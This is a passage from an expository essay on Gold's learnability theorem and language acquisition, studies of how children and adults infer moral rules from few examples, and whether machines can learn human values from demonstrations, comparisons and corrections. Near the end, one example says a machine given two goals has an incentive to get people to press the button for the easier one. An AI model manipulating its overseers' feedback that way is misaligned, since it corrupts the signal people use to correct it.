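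If these findings are typical, many children do get negative examples, but that does not show they need them. Dupre cites research on Kaluli speakers in Papua New Guinea, who do not treat infants as partners in conversation, and on Samoan caregivers, who typically do not hold extended conversations with infants. There is no evidence that these children learn language later or less well. However, the research describes how adults treat infants, and older children in these communities may still hear their errors reformulated.

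Reformulations also provide far less information than Gold's informant, which eventually labels every string, because an adult can reformulate only what the child has said. If a child's grammar allows too many sentences but the child never says the extra ones, adults will have nothing to correct. But a learner may not need every label, since a single marked string was enough to rule out L∞ in Gold's chain.

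### Where a constraint could come from

The theorem does not support step 2. As Johnson points out, Gold's model does not include innateness. The proof depends on which languages are in the class, not on why they are there. Limited memory or earlier learning about how people communicate could keep children from considering some grammars.

The explanation might also lie in the history of languages. Features that children find hard to learn may disappear as a language passes from one generation to the next, leaving languages that suit the learning abilities children already have. Dupre objects that this cannot explain recent languages such as Nicaraguan Sign Language. It grew out of gestures that deaf children had developed at home, and it has characteristic features of older languages that its first learners had never encountered. Dupre concedes that nativists need a further argument to show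 that the source of these features is specific to language.

### Two meanings of "learnable"

Johnson's main objection is that steps 1 and 4 rely on different senses of "learnable". Gold's theorem supports step 1 only if the word means *identifiable* in the limit. Step 4 seems obviously true because children do learn their languages, but in a different sense, which Johnson calls *acquirable*. Roughly, a class of human languages is acquirable if almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment for one of its languages, will acquire between the ages of one and five that language or something similar enough.

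| | Identifiable | Acquirable |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | Every text, however odd or repetitive | Almost every normal environment |
| Time | Any finite time, with no upper limit | By about the age of five |
| Accuracy | Exactly the target language | The target or a sufficiently similar language |
| Learners | At least one function | Almost every normal child |

Acquirability is stricter than Gold's standard about how soon learning must happen and how many learners must succeed. But it is looser about which environments they must succeed in and how accurate they must be, so neither standard implies the other.

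For example, the class of all finite languages is identifiable, because a learner can memorize every string. But no child could memorize a trillion unrelated sentences by the age of five, so the class is not acquirable.

For the opposite case, suppose that the languages in Gold's chain were human languages, and that almost every day parents used every string of up to 20 a's that their language allowed, but hardly ever used longer strings. Children who noticed which short strings were missing could learn any of the smaller languages. Those who heard all 20 short strings could settle on L∞, which would differ from the target at most in strings that hardly anyone used. The chain would be acquirable, although no learner can identify it.

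Gold's model also gives the learner unlimited time, which a child doesn't have. Morgan estimated that a child needs about 4,280,000 sentences, or about 2,900 a day over four years.

The argument therefore has an unsupported step whichever way "learnable" is read. If it means acquirable, step 4 is true, but nobody has given a reason to believe step 1, since Gold's theorem is about identifiability. If it means identifiable, the theorem supports step 1, but there is no reason to believe step 4. Children learn languages in normal surroundings, but that does not show that they, or any other learner, could learn them from every possible text.

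Johnson compares Gold's theorem with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic. This causes no trouble for real calculators, because the truths they miss do not come up in ordinary use. Likewise, the texts on which a learner fails may not occur in any normal childhood.

Johnson does not prove that misleading texts never occur, and an ordinary-looking text can mislead a learner if some construction is much rarer than the learner expects. But those who use the theorem to argue for innate grammar must show that children encounter such texts, and the theorem does not show this. Pinker partly anticipated this objection in 1979. He reasoned that since children succeed where Gold's learner fails, some feature of Gold's model must be responsible, and he named the criterion for success as one possibility.

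### The need for some restriction

Nativists can argue without Gold's theorem that children must favor some hypotheses over others. Pinker gives the example of a learner that has heard only "the dog barks". The language could consist of that sentence alone, all three-word strings, all article-noun-verb sequences, or all English sentences. More examples would rule out some of these, but infinitely many grammars fit any finite sample. A learner that goes beyond its examples must therefore prefer some of those grammars to others, whatever standard of success we apply.

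This argument is sound, and empiricists accept it, but it does not show that the preference is specific to language. To show that, nativists cite particular things that speakers know. In Dupre's example, "Selim will sell his car" corresponds to the question "What will Selim sell?" By analogy, "Selim will sell his car and his bike" might seem to allow "What will Selim sell his car and?" English speakers all reject that question, although as children they presumably heard only acceptable ones. It is hard to think of anything outside language from which they could have learned the rule.

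Some evidence suggests that children also avoid guesses that are too large. In English, "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" normally means that Ted ordered neither. The corresponding Mandarin sentence means that Ted skipped at least one of them, which is true in more situations. A child who wrongly adopted the broader meaning for English would never hear a sentence that refuted it, because it is true whenever the narrower one is. Dupre reports that children learning Mandarin, Japanese, Russian and Turkish start with the narrower meaning, as the subset principle predicts, even though adults around them use the broader one. But in a related study of Korean, children seemed to choose between the meanings at random.

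Clark and Lappin accept that learners have biases but deny that Gold's theorem limits the hypotheses a learner can consider. They distinguish a learner's *hypothesis class*, the languages it might guess on some input, from its *learnable class*, the languages it identifies on every text. The theorem restricts only the learnable class.

In one of their examples, the learner assumes that shorter strings come before longer ones. When the first string of a new length arrives, it concludes that any shorter string it has not seen is outside the language, and guesses a context-sensitive grammar that fits. If one of those strings turns up later, the learner abandons the assumption and from then on guesses that the language contains only the strings it has seen. This learner can identify any context-sensitive language from examples ordered by length, but the only languages it identifies on every text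 are the finite ones.

The linguist Charles Yang wrote in 2008 that learning is impossible unless prior knowledge tightly constrains the hypotheses. Clark and Lappin reply that this follows from Gold's theorem only if learners never guess a language that they could not identify on every text. They see no good evidence that children restrict their guesses in this way, and some successful algorithms cannot. One algorithm learns languages in which any two phrases that can occur in the same context are interchangeable everywhere. No program can always determine whether a context-free grammar generates such a language, so the algorithm sometimes has to guess grammars that don't.

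By the argument from locking sequences, the theorem requires only that a child who would learn English from every text would fail to learn some finite language made up of English sentences. Any child who generalizes from a limited sample fails in this way, whether or not the tendency to generalize is specific to language.

Clark and Lappin think the amount of computation is the more serious obstacle. Pinker had calculated that a learner trying every finite-state grammar with seven words and seven auxiliary symbols would have to test more than 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant later showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some regular languages, including certain finite ones, are too hard to learn efficiently even from labeled examples. Such results concern the worst cases, and human languages may be among the easier ones.

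Clark and Lappin suggest that languages are easier to learn when their grammatical categories correspond to patterns a learner can observe, such as which phrases can replace each other. English categories match these patterns only loosely. For example, "fish" can replace "quickly" in "They eat quickly", but "quickly" cannot replace "fish" in "Fish is cheap". Clark and Lappin describe more flexible grammars in which categories can overlap, and they take the fact that efficient algorithms can learn these grammars as support for the view that children learn grammar mainly from data.

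### Sets of sentences and mental grammars

Chomsky had a different reason for doubting that such results apply to children. In 1986 he warned that work based on Gold's model concerns *E-language*, a set of sentences, whereas linguists should study *I-language*, the state of a speaker's mind that lets them speak the language. He also objected that the model ignores the structure that a grammar assigns to each sentence.

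Howard Lasnik had made a similar objection in 1978, writing that children acquire a grammar, not a set of sentences. Levelt replied that Gold's learner also guesses a grammar, since nobody could learn an infinite list. Johnson answers Chomsky in a similar way. The model represents learning as a function from examples to guesses, and we can take each guess to be a state of the learner's brain.

Johnson illustrates the point about structure with two grammars that both produce every even-length string of a's. One adds two a's at the end of the string, so it builds aaaa as [[aa]aa]. The other adds one a at each end, so it builds aaaa as [a[aa]a]. A learner that finds the right grammar, including the structure, has also found the right set of strings. Requiring the right structure therefore cannot make an unlearnable class learnable.

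This answer works if the learner sees only strings. If the examples also show the strings' structure, as Johnson allows, the theorem applies only if the languages still form a chain when the same string with two different structures counts as two different examples, and they may not. Every class in Gold's table became learnable when the learner also received a record of how a machine processed each string. Children do not hear sentences with brackets in them, but Levelt, like Wexler and his colleagues, thought that children could get some information about structure from meaning.

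Chomsky also suggested that human biology might allow exactly 83 grammars, each so powerful that no program could always decide whether a string was grammatical. A child might still choose among them easily. Levelt objected that even with two such grammars, a child who tested a sentence against the wrong one might wait forever for an answer.

Chomsky was right by Gold's standard, because a learner with a short table of test strings can identify any finite class of languages. Levelt's objection applies to a child who has to work out how the grammars differ, but a child born with 83 grammars could also be born with the table.

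### Artificial learners of grammar

Researchers can now study what artificial learners achieve without a built-in human grammar. In *On the goals of linguistic theory*, Portelance and Jasbi (2024) reconsider Chomsky's theories because humans may no longer be the only learners of natural language. Flammarion and colleagues describe large language models' ability to write new, grammatical sentences after training on positive examples alone as a "remarkable empirical success".

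This is evidence against step 1 of the nativist argument if "learnable" means something close to "acquirable". But it does not show how children learn. The leading models train on far more words than any child hears, and children could have an innate grammar even if a network succeeds without one.

Other researchers have built learners that need less data. In 2022, Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi tested one that searches for a program to explain the strings it has seen, and can in principle consider any computation. It found the right rule for almost all of 74 artificial languages from small samples of correct strings. One was *Equal*, whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

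A preference for simple programs would not be enough on its own. Pinker explains that a learner that always chose the simplest grammar would never learn a complicated language, because a very simple grammar generates every possible string and so fits any text. Yang and Piantadosi's learner, like Horning's, also considers how probable the examples are under each program, which counts against programs that allow too many strings. Its success shows that learning from positive examples does not always require a narrow range of hypotheses, though the languages it learned were tiny compared with English.

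In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths combined the two approaches. They trained a neural network on many artificial languages until it could learn new ones from a few examples, then trained it on ordinary English sentences, from which it learned aspects of English syntax. The network started on English with preferences acquired from the artificial languages, but this bias did not rule out in advance every grammar that no human language has.

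Such learners also differ from Gold's in memory. Flammarion and colleagues argue that speakers with limited memory can produce only regular languages. If a child could assume that some automaton with at most s states recognizes the target language, the class of candidates would be finite and therefore learnable. Identifying the language exactly would still require exponential memory.

Their learner with less memory is guaranteed to capture a grammatical string only if the string has at least 2s − 1 symbols. If the symbols are words and s is 1,000, which is probably too low for English, the guarantee covers only sentences of 1,999 words or more, so the learner might omit every sentence a child ever hears.

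## How people learn moral rules from a few examples

Children learn which acts are forbidden partly by seeing which ones adults object to. If the target is the set of forbidden acts, each violation that an adult points out is a positive example. A boy whose teacher scolds him for making a classmate cry learns that this act is forbidden, but not how far the rule extends. It might forbid only making people cry, or it might also forbid letting someone else do it. The subset problem arises again here, because every violation of the narrower rule also violates the wider one, so no number of scoldings for making people cry can refute the wider rule.

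Adults rarely state a moral rule to children in full. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of conversations between parents and young children, in which explicit instruction about moral rules was rare and usually amounted to "no!" or "don't!" Yet children as young as three have a subtle understanding of rules. An explanation of how they learn them therefore has to work with a few examples and without anyone saying where the rule stops applying.

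One explanation for the distinctions people draw between forbidden and permitted acts is that their emotions produce them. Another is that people have an innate moral grammar, like the one Chomsky proposed for language. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues instead that children could infer narrow rules from their evidence by using the size principle. When two hypotheses both fit examples drawn at random, this principle favors the one that covers fewer cases.

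### Working out the size principle

Nichols and colleagues illustrate the principle with dice. Someone rolls 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1 with a die that has either four sides or ten. Either die can produce these rolls, but each roll is 2.5 times as probable with the four-sided die, so all eight together are about 1,500 times as probable.

Suppose a parent objects to mud on the carpet. The narrow rule forbids four kinds of case in which a child brings the mud in. The wide rule forbids those and four more, in which the child finds mud there and leaves it. If violations come up at random and every kind is equally likely, a particular sequence of five violations of the narrow rule has probability (1/4)⁵ under that rule and (1/8)⁵ under the wide one. The examples therefore favor the narrow rule by 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1. A child who had thought the wide rule four times as likely beforehand would now favor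 the narrow one by 8 to 1. A single scolding for leaving mud the child found there would still refute the narrow rule.

Young children seem to reason this way about words. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) describes a study in which three- and four-year-olds heard a new word applied to one Dalmatian and extended it to dogs in general. When they heard it applied to three Dalmatians, they extended it only to Dalmatians. If the word meant "dog", three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence.

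The same reasoning could explain other moral distinctions, such as the one between intended and foreseen harm. In a review of *Rational Rules*, the 2021 book in which Shaun Nichols develops the account, May (2023) gives the example of a child who makes a classmate cry. The child might do it on purpose, to create a diversion, or might set off the fire alarm knowing that the noise will make the classmate cry. A rule against intentionally making others cry covers fewer cases than a rule against knowingly making them cry, so examples of intentional harm favor the narrower rule.

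But the figure of 32 to 1 depends on which violations the child hears about. Parents may notice a child who tracks in mud far more often than one who walks past it. Suppose that even under the wide rule, 90 percent of scoldings would be for tracking mud in. Then five such scoldings favor the narrow rule by only (1/0.9)⁵, or about 1.7 to 1. A child who ignored this difference in what parents notice would be too confident that leaving the mud is allowed.

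### Experiments with invented rules

To find out how people interpret a new rule, Nichols and colleagues showed participants sample violations of it. From a single violation, in which somebody intentionally caused an outcome, participants inferred that the rule was *act-based*, meaning that it prohibited causing the outcome but not allowing it. The size principle doesn't fully explain this inference from one example unless the wide rule covers many more cases than the narrow one. In the mud example, one violation favors the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. The participants may therefore have expected an act-based rule before they saw any evidence.

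Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose that people acquire this expectation because most of the rules they learn are act-based, though it could instead be innate. Ayars and Nichols call such a general belief about rules an *overhypothesis*, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If this proposal is right, teaching people rules of a different form should change what form they expect the next rule to take.

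Ayars and Nichols tested this in three studies. In the first, participants learned either three act-based rules or three *consequence-based* rules, which also prohibited allowing the outcome. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that a further rule prohibited allowing its outcome. In the second study, this expectation was stronger among participants who had seen three consequence-based rules than among those who had seen one. The third used laws as examples, and participants who had seen laws that applied even to accidents were more likely to think that a new rule did too.

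These results show that a few examples can shift people's expectation of act-based rules. They don't show that the expectation came from experience, because people could be born with it and still revise it when they meet other kinds of rules.

### Learning whom a rule applies to

Rules also differ in whom they cover. Partington and colleagues cite the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's example of the Mbuti of central Africa, who thought it wrong to steal from each other but not from villagers. The hypotheses are again nested, since a rule for one group covers fewer people than a rule for everyone.

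Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, tested how 480 adults choose between such hypotheses. Most participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video that identified four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule, and judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

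The experimenters varied the size of the violators' group. If the rule applied to everyone, it would be a surprising coincidence for four violators to all come from a small minority, but not for them to all come from a large majority. The table compares participants' judgments with the odds that the size principle gives for the narrow rule.

| Violators' group as a share of the island | Odds favoring the narrow rule | Judgments that the other group was also covered |
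|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 48% |

The judgments change in the predicted direction, which counts against the idea that people automatically confine a rule to the group in which they see it. But participants chose the wide rule much more often than the size principle alone predicts. The paper attributes this to a prior expectation that rules apply broadly, but no single expectation fits all three rows. If we treat the percentages as degrees of belief, participants would have had to start out favoring the wide rule by about 240 to 1 in the first row, 10 to 1 in the second and just over 2 to 1 in the third. They responded to the evidence less strongly than the model predicts, perhaps because they did not treat the four violators as independent random draws.

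The 2023 paper extended the task to 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds took the groups' sizes into account. Five- and six-year-olds generally applied the rule to both groups regardless of size, although their descriptions of the rule showed some sensitivity to the evidence. The younger children's judgments count against the claim that the size principle explains how young children acquire narrow rules. They also conflict with the subset principle of guessing the smallest set that fits, so these children would need some way to correct rules that are too wide.

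### Acts that nobody has mentioned

People never learn whether most of the acts open to them are allowed, so they need a default rule. The legal scholar John Mikhail, a leading defender of innate moral grammar, describes two such *closure principles*: *natural liberty*, under which whatever is not forbidden is permitted, and *residual prohibition*, under which whatever is not permitted is forbidden.

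Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, predicted that people would choose between these defaults according to the kind of rules they had been taught. The prediction assumes that learners expect a teacher to know the rules and state the most informative ones. If the teacher lists prohibitions, learners infer that all other acts are permitted, because the teacher would have listed any other forbidden act. If the teacher lists permissions, they infer that all other acts are forbidden. In both cases they take the list to be complete, just as a learner can identify any finite language by guessing exactly the set of examples seen so far.

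Their experiments supported the prediction. *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 80 adults. Participants read about mice on a farm with four barns. Half learned that mice may visit the red and yellow barns, and half learned that mice must not visit those two. Everyone then rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average rating was 1.93 after permissions and 5.74 after prohibitions.

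The story also said that the mice's rule book had only two rules, so it is much safer to draw conclusions from what the book leaves out. Children have no assurance that the rules their parents have told them so far are the only ones.

Some earlier experiments gave weaker evidence for residual prohibition. *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) reports two, with 114 and 49 participants. People who had learned prohibitions inferred natural liberty, but people who had learned permissions answered no differently from chance. One participant reasoned that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule" about it.

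Participants who learned one rule of each kind tended toward natural liberty, so the two defaults aren't evenly balanced. Nichols and Gaus also found that people were less willing to infer that an unmentioned act is permitted when the act might cause harm. People therefore rely on what they already believe about harm as well as on the form of the rules.

Stegall and colleagues tested the mouse story with 103 of a planned 120 children aged four to six. After prohibitions, 25 of 35 children said visiting the green barn was okay, and older children were more likely to say so. After permissions, 23 of 34 said it was not okay, a result just short of statistical significance.

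Children and adults differed when the rules were obligations. They were told in two statements that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns, with no mention of the green barn. Adults tended to think that the green barn was not forbidden, while 23 of 33 children said that going there was not okay. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children may confuse what one ought to do with what one can do, or that American adults may put a high value on free choice.

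### The dispute over innate moral grammar

Nativists about morality point to judgments people make without being able to state the rule behind them. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but not to push someone in front of it to save the five. These judgments fit the *doctrine of double effect*, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing equal harm as a side effect. According to Lopez, Mikhail argues that children are unlikely to learn such an abstract distinction from instruction or experience, and that an innate moral faculty is a better explanation.

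Lopez replies that children may see more evidence of such distinctions than nativists suppose. For example, adults may scold a child more harshly for taking another child's cookie than for failing to share. After seeing a few different situations like this, a child could infer that causing harm is generally worse than failing to prevent it.

Nativists object that this account assumes the learner already has the candidate rules. A child can use the size principle to compare "do not cause this" with "do not cause or allow this", but the principle does not explain why the child considers those two rules rather than countless others that fit the same examples, such as a rule that applies only on weekdays. The child must also already have the concepts of agent, intention, cause and wrong. With only two candidate rules, the child would not need probabilities to learn in Gold's sense, because every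 finite class is learnable.

Empiricists answer that the candidates can come from knowledge that is not specifically moral. People use the concepts of cause and intention to understand all kinds of events, and Partington and colleagues suggest that learners use familiar social groups as candidates for whom a rule covers. Lopez accepts that children probably have innate social and normative capacities, but doubts that these include a faculty devoted to morality. As with grammar, both sides accept that something restricts or ranks the candidates. Empiricists explain the concept of wrongness itself less completely, because the experiments begin by telling participants that some act breaks a rule.

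Nativists also point out that they never claimed learning was logically impossible, only that it was improbable given what children experience. Experiments in which adults infer a rule from well-chosen examples can't settle whether it is improbable. Records of what children hear are more relevant, and May reports that Nichols uses recorded conversations in which adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. This fits the claim that children's evidence favors narrow rules, but it doesn't show that children infer narrow rules from that evidence.

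### From single rules to a whole morality

The experiments show that adults, and to some extent children, can use a handful of examples to choose among a few versions of one rule. But a morality has many rules, which have exceptions and can conflict. Nativists say an adequate theory must explain principles such as self-defense, duress, provocation and negligence, and participants in these experiments did not have to infer any principle of that kind.

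The size principle is also much slower at finding small exceptions. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of lie, and the learner has to decide whether all of them are forbidden or all except white lies. Each example of a condemned lie that isn't a white lie favors the rule with the exception by only 1,000 to 999. Reaching odds of 32 to 1 would take about 3,500 examples, compared with five in the mud case. May suggests that people learn the exception faster by noticing that nobody gets punished for white lies and that hearing one does not hurt much. These observations give them evidence about permitted acts as well as forbidden ones.

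Adding candidate rules creates another problem, because a learner that watches behavior may conclude that an act is forbidden just because nobody happens to perform it. Simulated learners in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) learned more of the real norms over time, but they also inferred many that did not exist.

People also learn from the results of following a rule. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave 2,328 participants 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favored one choice and cost–benefit reasoning favored the other. Participants saw what happened after each choice and shifted toward whichever approach had produced better consequences. They were learning how much to rely on moral rules, which the experiments on the scope of a rule do not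 measure.

May's main criticism is that Nichols's account concentrates on children who accept what they are told, whereas adults sometimes revise the rules themselves. American attitudes toward gay people changed within a few decades across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so the change did not come mainly from younger people learning different rules than their parents had. May thinks a larger cause was that people's friends and relatives came out, and people could not consistently respect those relationships while condemning other gay people.

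The examples in the size-principle account come from what parents or society treat as violations, and society may be wrong. A child in a society that punishes people unjustly could infer its rules perfectly and still have false beliefs about what is right.

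## Whether the theorem limits what a machine can learn about human values

The study of language learning seems to support two opposite conclusions about whether a machine can learn human values from examples of good conduct. One is that it cannot, because Gold proved that correct examples are not enough. The other is that it can, because children reliably master grammars that linguists still cannot write down in full, which shows that very complex targets are learnable.

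Nobody seems to have published a version of the pessimistic argument that applies Gold's theorem to values themselves. The nearest work is by Anastasopoulos and colleagues, who use Gold's model to study which outputs a chatbot must avoid. They say they do not mean to invalidate empirical research on safety. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) suggests that human values may be unlearnable, but its reason is the amount of computation that learning them might take. The application below is therefore new, and its conclusion depends on what kind of thing we take values to be.

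### Values as a set of permitted acts

Suppose a person's values are a set of permitted acts, each described by a string. A text is then a sequence of permitted acts in which every permitted act eventually appears.

Such sets can easily have Gold's structure. For example, codes of conduct for public officials might differ only in their rule about gifts. Code Gₙ lets an official accept any gift worth up to n dollars, and G∞ sets no limit. Each code permits everything the previous one does and one more size of gift, so the codes form an ascending chain whose union is G∞. No learner can identify every code in this class from permitted acts alone. If a machine sees officials accept gifts of $5, $20 and $45 and concludes that there is no limit, no later example of proper conduct can correct it.

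The result depends on which acts the machine sees. Suppose it sees violations instead, including theft, which all the codes forbid. If the target is G₅₀, the violations also include gifts worth $900, $120 and eventually $51. The machine can guess that the limit is one dollar below the smallest gift it has seen among the violations, or that there is no limit if it has seen no gifts. With this rule, it eventually settles on the right code whichever one is the target, even though the class of codes is the same as before.

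For other rules, the reverse is true. Suppose a former official must wait at least n years before joining a company they used to regulate, or may never join one. A learner can identify the waiting period from permitted moves, because the shortest permitted wait eventually appears, but not from violations. If every violation so far happened within 5 years, the ban could last 5, 10 or 30 years or be permanent, and only a violation after a longer wait would rule out any of these. If the class contains every combination of a gift limit and a waiting period, neither kind of example is enough on its own.

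But the pessimistic conclusion still doesn't follow, because it depends on an endless chain of codes. No gift is worth more than all the money in the world, and a designer who assumes any such ceiling leaves only finitely many codes. More generally, the moral codes that fit into a fixed number of bits form a finite class, which is learnable from positive examples. The subset problem remains even in the finite case. A machine that always guesses the strictest code consistent with its examples will be too strict until it sees a gift at the limit, and a machine that guesses a more permissive code may never receive an example that corrects it.

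### Values as a ranking

Economists and AI researchers more often represent values as a ranking of options. We can treat a ranking as the set of all pairs (x, y) where x is better than y. A text is then an endless series of correct comparisons.

A *strict* ranking of all options places one of any two options above the other. If two such rankings differ, they disagree about some pair, so one contains (x, y), meaning that x ranks above y, and the other contains (y, x). Neither can contain everything in the other, because it would then rank x above y and y above x. A tell-tale set therefore has no smaller candidates to exclude, and any single comparison serves as one. By Angluin's theorem, for any countable class of strict rankings, such as all those that a program can compute, some learner can identify every ranking in the class.

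A learner can identify a ranking from comparisons because each comparison is also a negative example. Learning that honesty is better than flattery rules out every ranking that puts flattery above honesty, so a text of comparisons is also an informant. The class of rankings must be countable, though. If there are infinitely many options, the class of all possible rankings is uncountable, and no learner can identify it.

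Rankings can again be nested if they allow ties. Suppose someone with values Rₙ prefers fewer people to be harmed, but regards any two outcomes that harm n or more people as equally bad, while someone with values R∞ always prefers the smaller number. If the data include only strict preferences, then R₁, R₂, R₃, ... form an ascending chain, with R∞ as its union. For example, a preference for 3 people harmed over 7 rules out R₁, R₂ and R₃, but it fits R₄, all the later ones and R∞. Gold's theorem therefore implies that no learner can identify all of these rankings.

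Options that a person cannot compare, such as a career in music and one in medicine, have the same effect. If a pair is missing from the data, the person may have no preference or may not have been asked yet. Recording replies of "equally good" or "I can't compare them" solves this, because each pair then eventually gets an answer and any countable class is learnable again.

Two people could rank all acts identically but draw the line between permitted and forbidden acts in different places. They would always give the same comparisons, so a machine that learned only from comparisons could not tell which acts each would forbid.

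### What real data contain

Real examples of human values differ from a text in several ways, some of which help a machine and some of which hinder it.

| Data | Are all the examples correct? | Does every case eventually appear? | Is there negative evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold's text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demonstrations of what people do | No, people sometimes act wrongly | No, people never perform most permitted acts | Only with assumptions about what they wanted |
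| Comparisons between two options | No, people misjudge | No, people compare few of the possible pairs | Yes, against the opposite order |
| Corrections of what a machine does | No, people misjudge | No, people correct only what they notice | Yes |

Comparisons are now the standard data for training language models. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a model to produce the kind of outputs people prefer, and related methods learn from the comparisons directly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. Relying on preferences may lose something, but it means that the usual data are not the purely positive examples that Gold's theorem is about.

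Errors are a greater problem for comparisons. If two rankings differ only in the order of two neighboring options, and the data may contain one false comparison, then a series that includes both orders fits either ranking, and no learner can tell which is right. Li and colleagues, who study pairs known only to differ, show that no learner can tell any two candidates apart if an adversary can add false pairs without limit. This holds even if the number of false pairs after n pairs grows as slowly as log log n, which is about three after a trillion pairs.

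Random errors do much less harm. If people misjudge a comparison 10 percent of the time, independently, the majority of 25 answers is wrong in fewer than one in a million cases. But collecting more answers does not remove a mistake that most people share. Smart and colleagues also describe a move toward synthetic data and language models as judges, and asking the same model 25 times would mostly repeat its mistakes.

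Corrections should help most, since a single marked string was enough to make Gold's chain learnable, but the machine has to receive them. Gold also assumes that every example is true, even when an adversary chooses the most misleading order. Arbital's *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives two reasons why human signals are not a reliable ground truth. People make mistakes, especially about complicated questions, and may not notice a problem until it is too late. The machine's own actions can also interfere with the signal. Suppose a machine must pursue one goal if a person presses button 1 and another if the person presses button 2. If the first goal is easier to achieve, the machine has an incentive to get button 1 pressed.

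### Inferring what is forbidden from safe behavior

Demonstrations don't include examples marked as violations, but a learner can infer some violations if it knows what the demonstrator was trying to do. If someone who wants the shortest route takes a longer one, the shorter route must have broken some rule. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes a method for robots based on this idea.

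Suppose a robot watches an expert drive a cart across a warehouse. The direct route is 10 meters long and crosses areas A, B and C, but the expert takes a 14-meter route around them. The robot's method has three steps.

1. It searches for routes that cost less than the expert's and that the cart could physically follow. To sample them, it starts from one such route, changes it by a random amount in a random direction while keeping it cheap and feasible, and repeats this many times.
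2. It divides the space into cells. Every cell on the expert's route must be safe, and every cheaper route must pass through at least one unsafe cell.
3. It looks for a way of marking cells as safe or unsafe that satisfies all these conditions.

The first demonstration shows only that at least one of A, B and C is forbidden. If the expert crosses A and C on other trips, B must be forbidden. Chou and his co-authors prove that their method can identify cells that are certain to be unsafe, though it may not find every forbidden cell.

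The same assumption removes Gold's obstacle in the gift example. Suppose we know that an official always takes the largest permitted gift. Offered gifts of $30, $50 and $80, the official takes the $50 one. This rules out G∞ and every limit of $80 or more, because under those codes the official would have taken the $80 gift. The learner can guess G∞ until the official turns down a gift larger than the one taken, then keep narrowing the range of possible limits. The learner identifies the code as long as, for any limit it might set, the official is eventually offered a gift exactly at that limit and one just above it. A positive example can now refute a guess that is too large, because it includes the alternatives as well as the choice.

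This is a form of indirect negative evidence. A learner that sees random examples needs to know how often an act would occur if it were permitted, while this learner needs to know how attractive the act would be. The method therefore finds only prohibitions that rule out something the expert would otherwise do. If an area of the warehouse is forbidden but no useful route crosses it, the learner cannot tell from the expert's trips that it is forbidden.

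The demonstrator also has to be good at the task, though Chou and his co-authors allow for some inefficiency if it has a known limit. If the demonstrator's route takes 12 minutes, and demonstrators are never more than 20 percent slower than the best permitted route, the robot can conclude that any route under 10 minutes is forbidden, but it can't tell whether an 11-minute route is.

Even with these assumptions, the demonstrations may fit infinitely many sets of rules. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, point out that a robot arm in a cluttered home often cannot find a movement that is safe under all of them. Their robot instead gives each possible set of rules a probability, discards those that the demonstrations contradict, and plans movements that are safe with a chosen probability. It revises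 the probabilities as it meets obstacles. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that reduces the uncertainty by requesting the demonstrations that would be most informative.

A larger field, *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, pursues the same goal. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as inferring, from experts' demonstrations, the implicit constraints they follow. Much of this research lets the learner experiment in its environment. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024), for instance, limits how many trials the learner needs. But a learner that does not yet know the rules may break them while exploring. For unfamiliar steps, *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations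 in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) balances caution against the rewards of steps that may be unsafe.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) introduced a learner that needs neither risky trials nor a ready-made model of how the robot moves. The learner builds such a model from the safe demonstrations, then uses it to simulate nearby behavior that would have earned more reward. It treats this behavior as evidence of what is forbidden. In simulated tasks, it recovered the constraints better than earlier methods that learn from recorded data, although those methods also used recordings of possibly unsafe behavior.

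All this research has to separate what the demonstrator wants from what the demonstrator isn't allowed to do. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the usual assumption that the reward, a numerical measure of success at the task, is already available. That is reasonable for a cart that should arrive quickly, but much less reasonable for human values, because the machine also has to learn what people want. An official who turns down an $80 gift may be obeying a rule or may just not want it.

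### What the amount of information does predict

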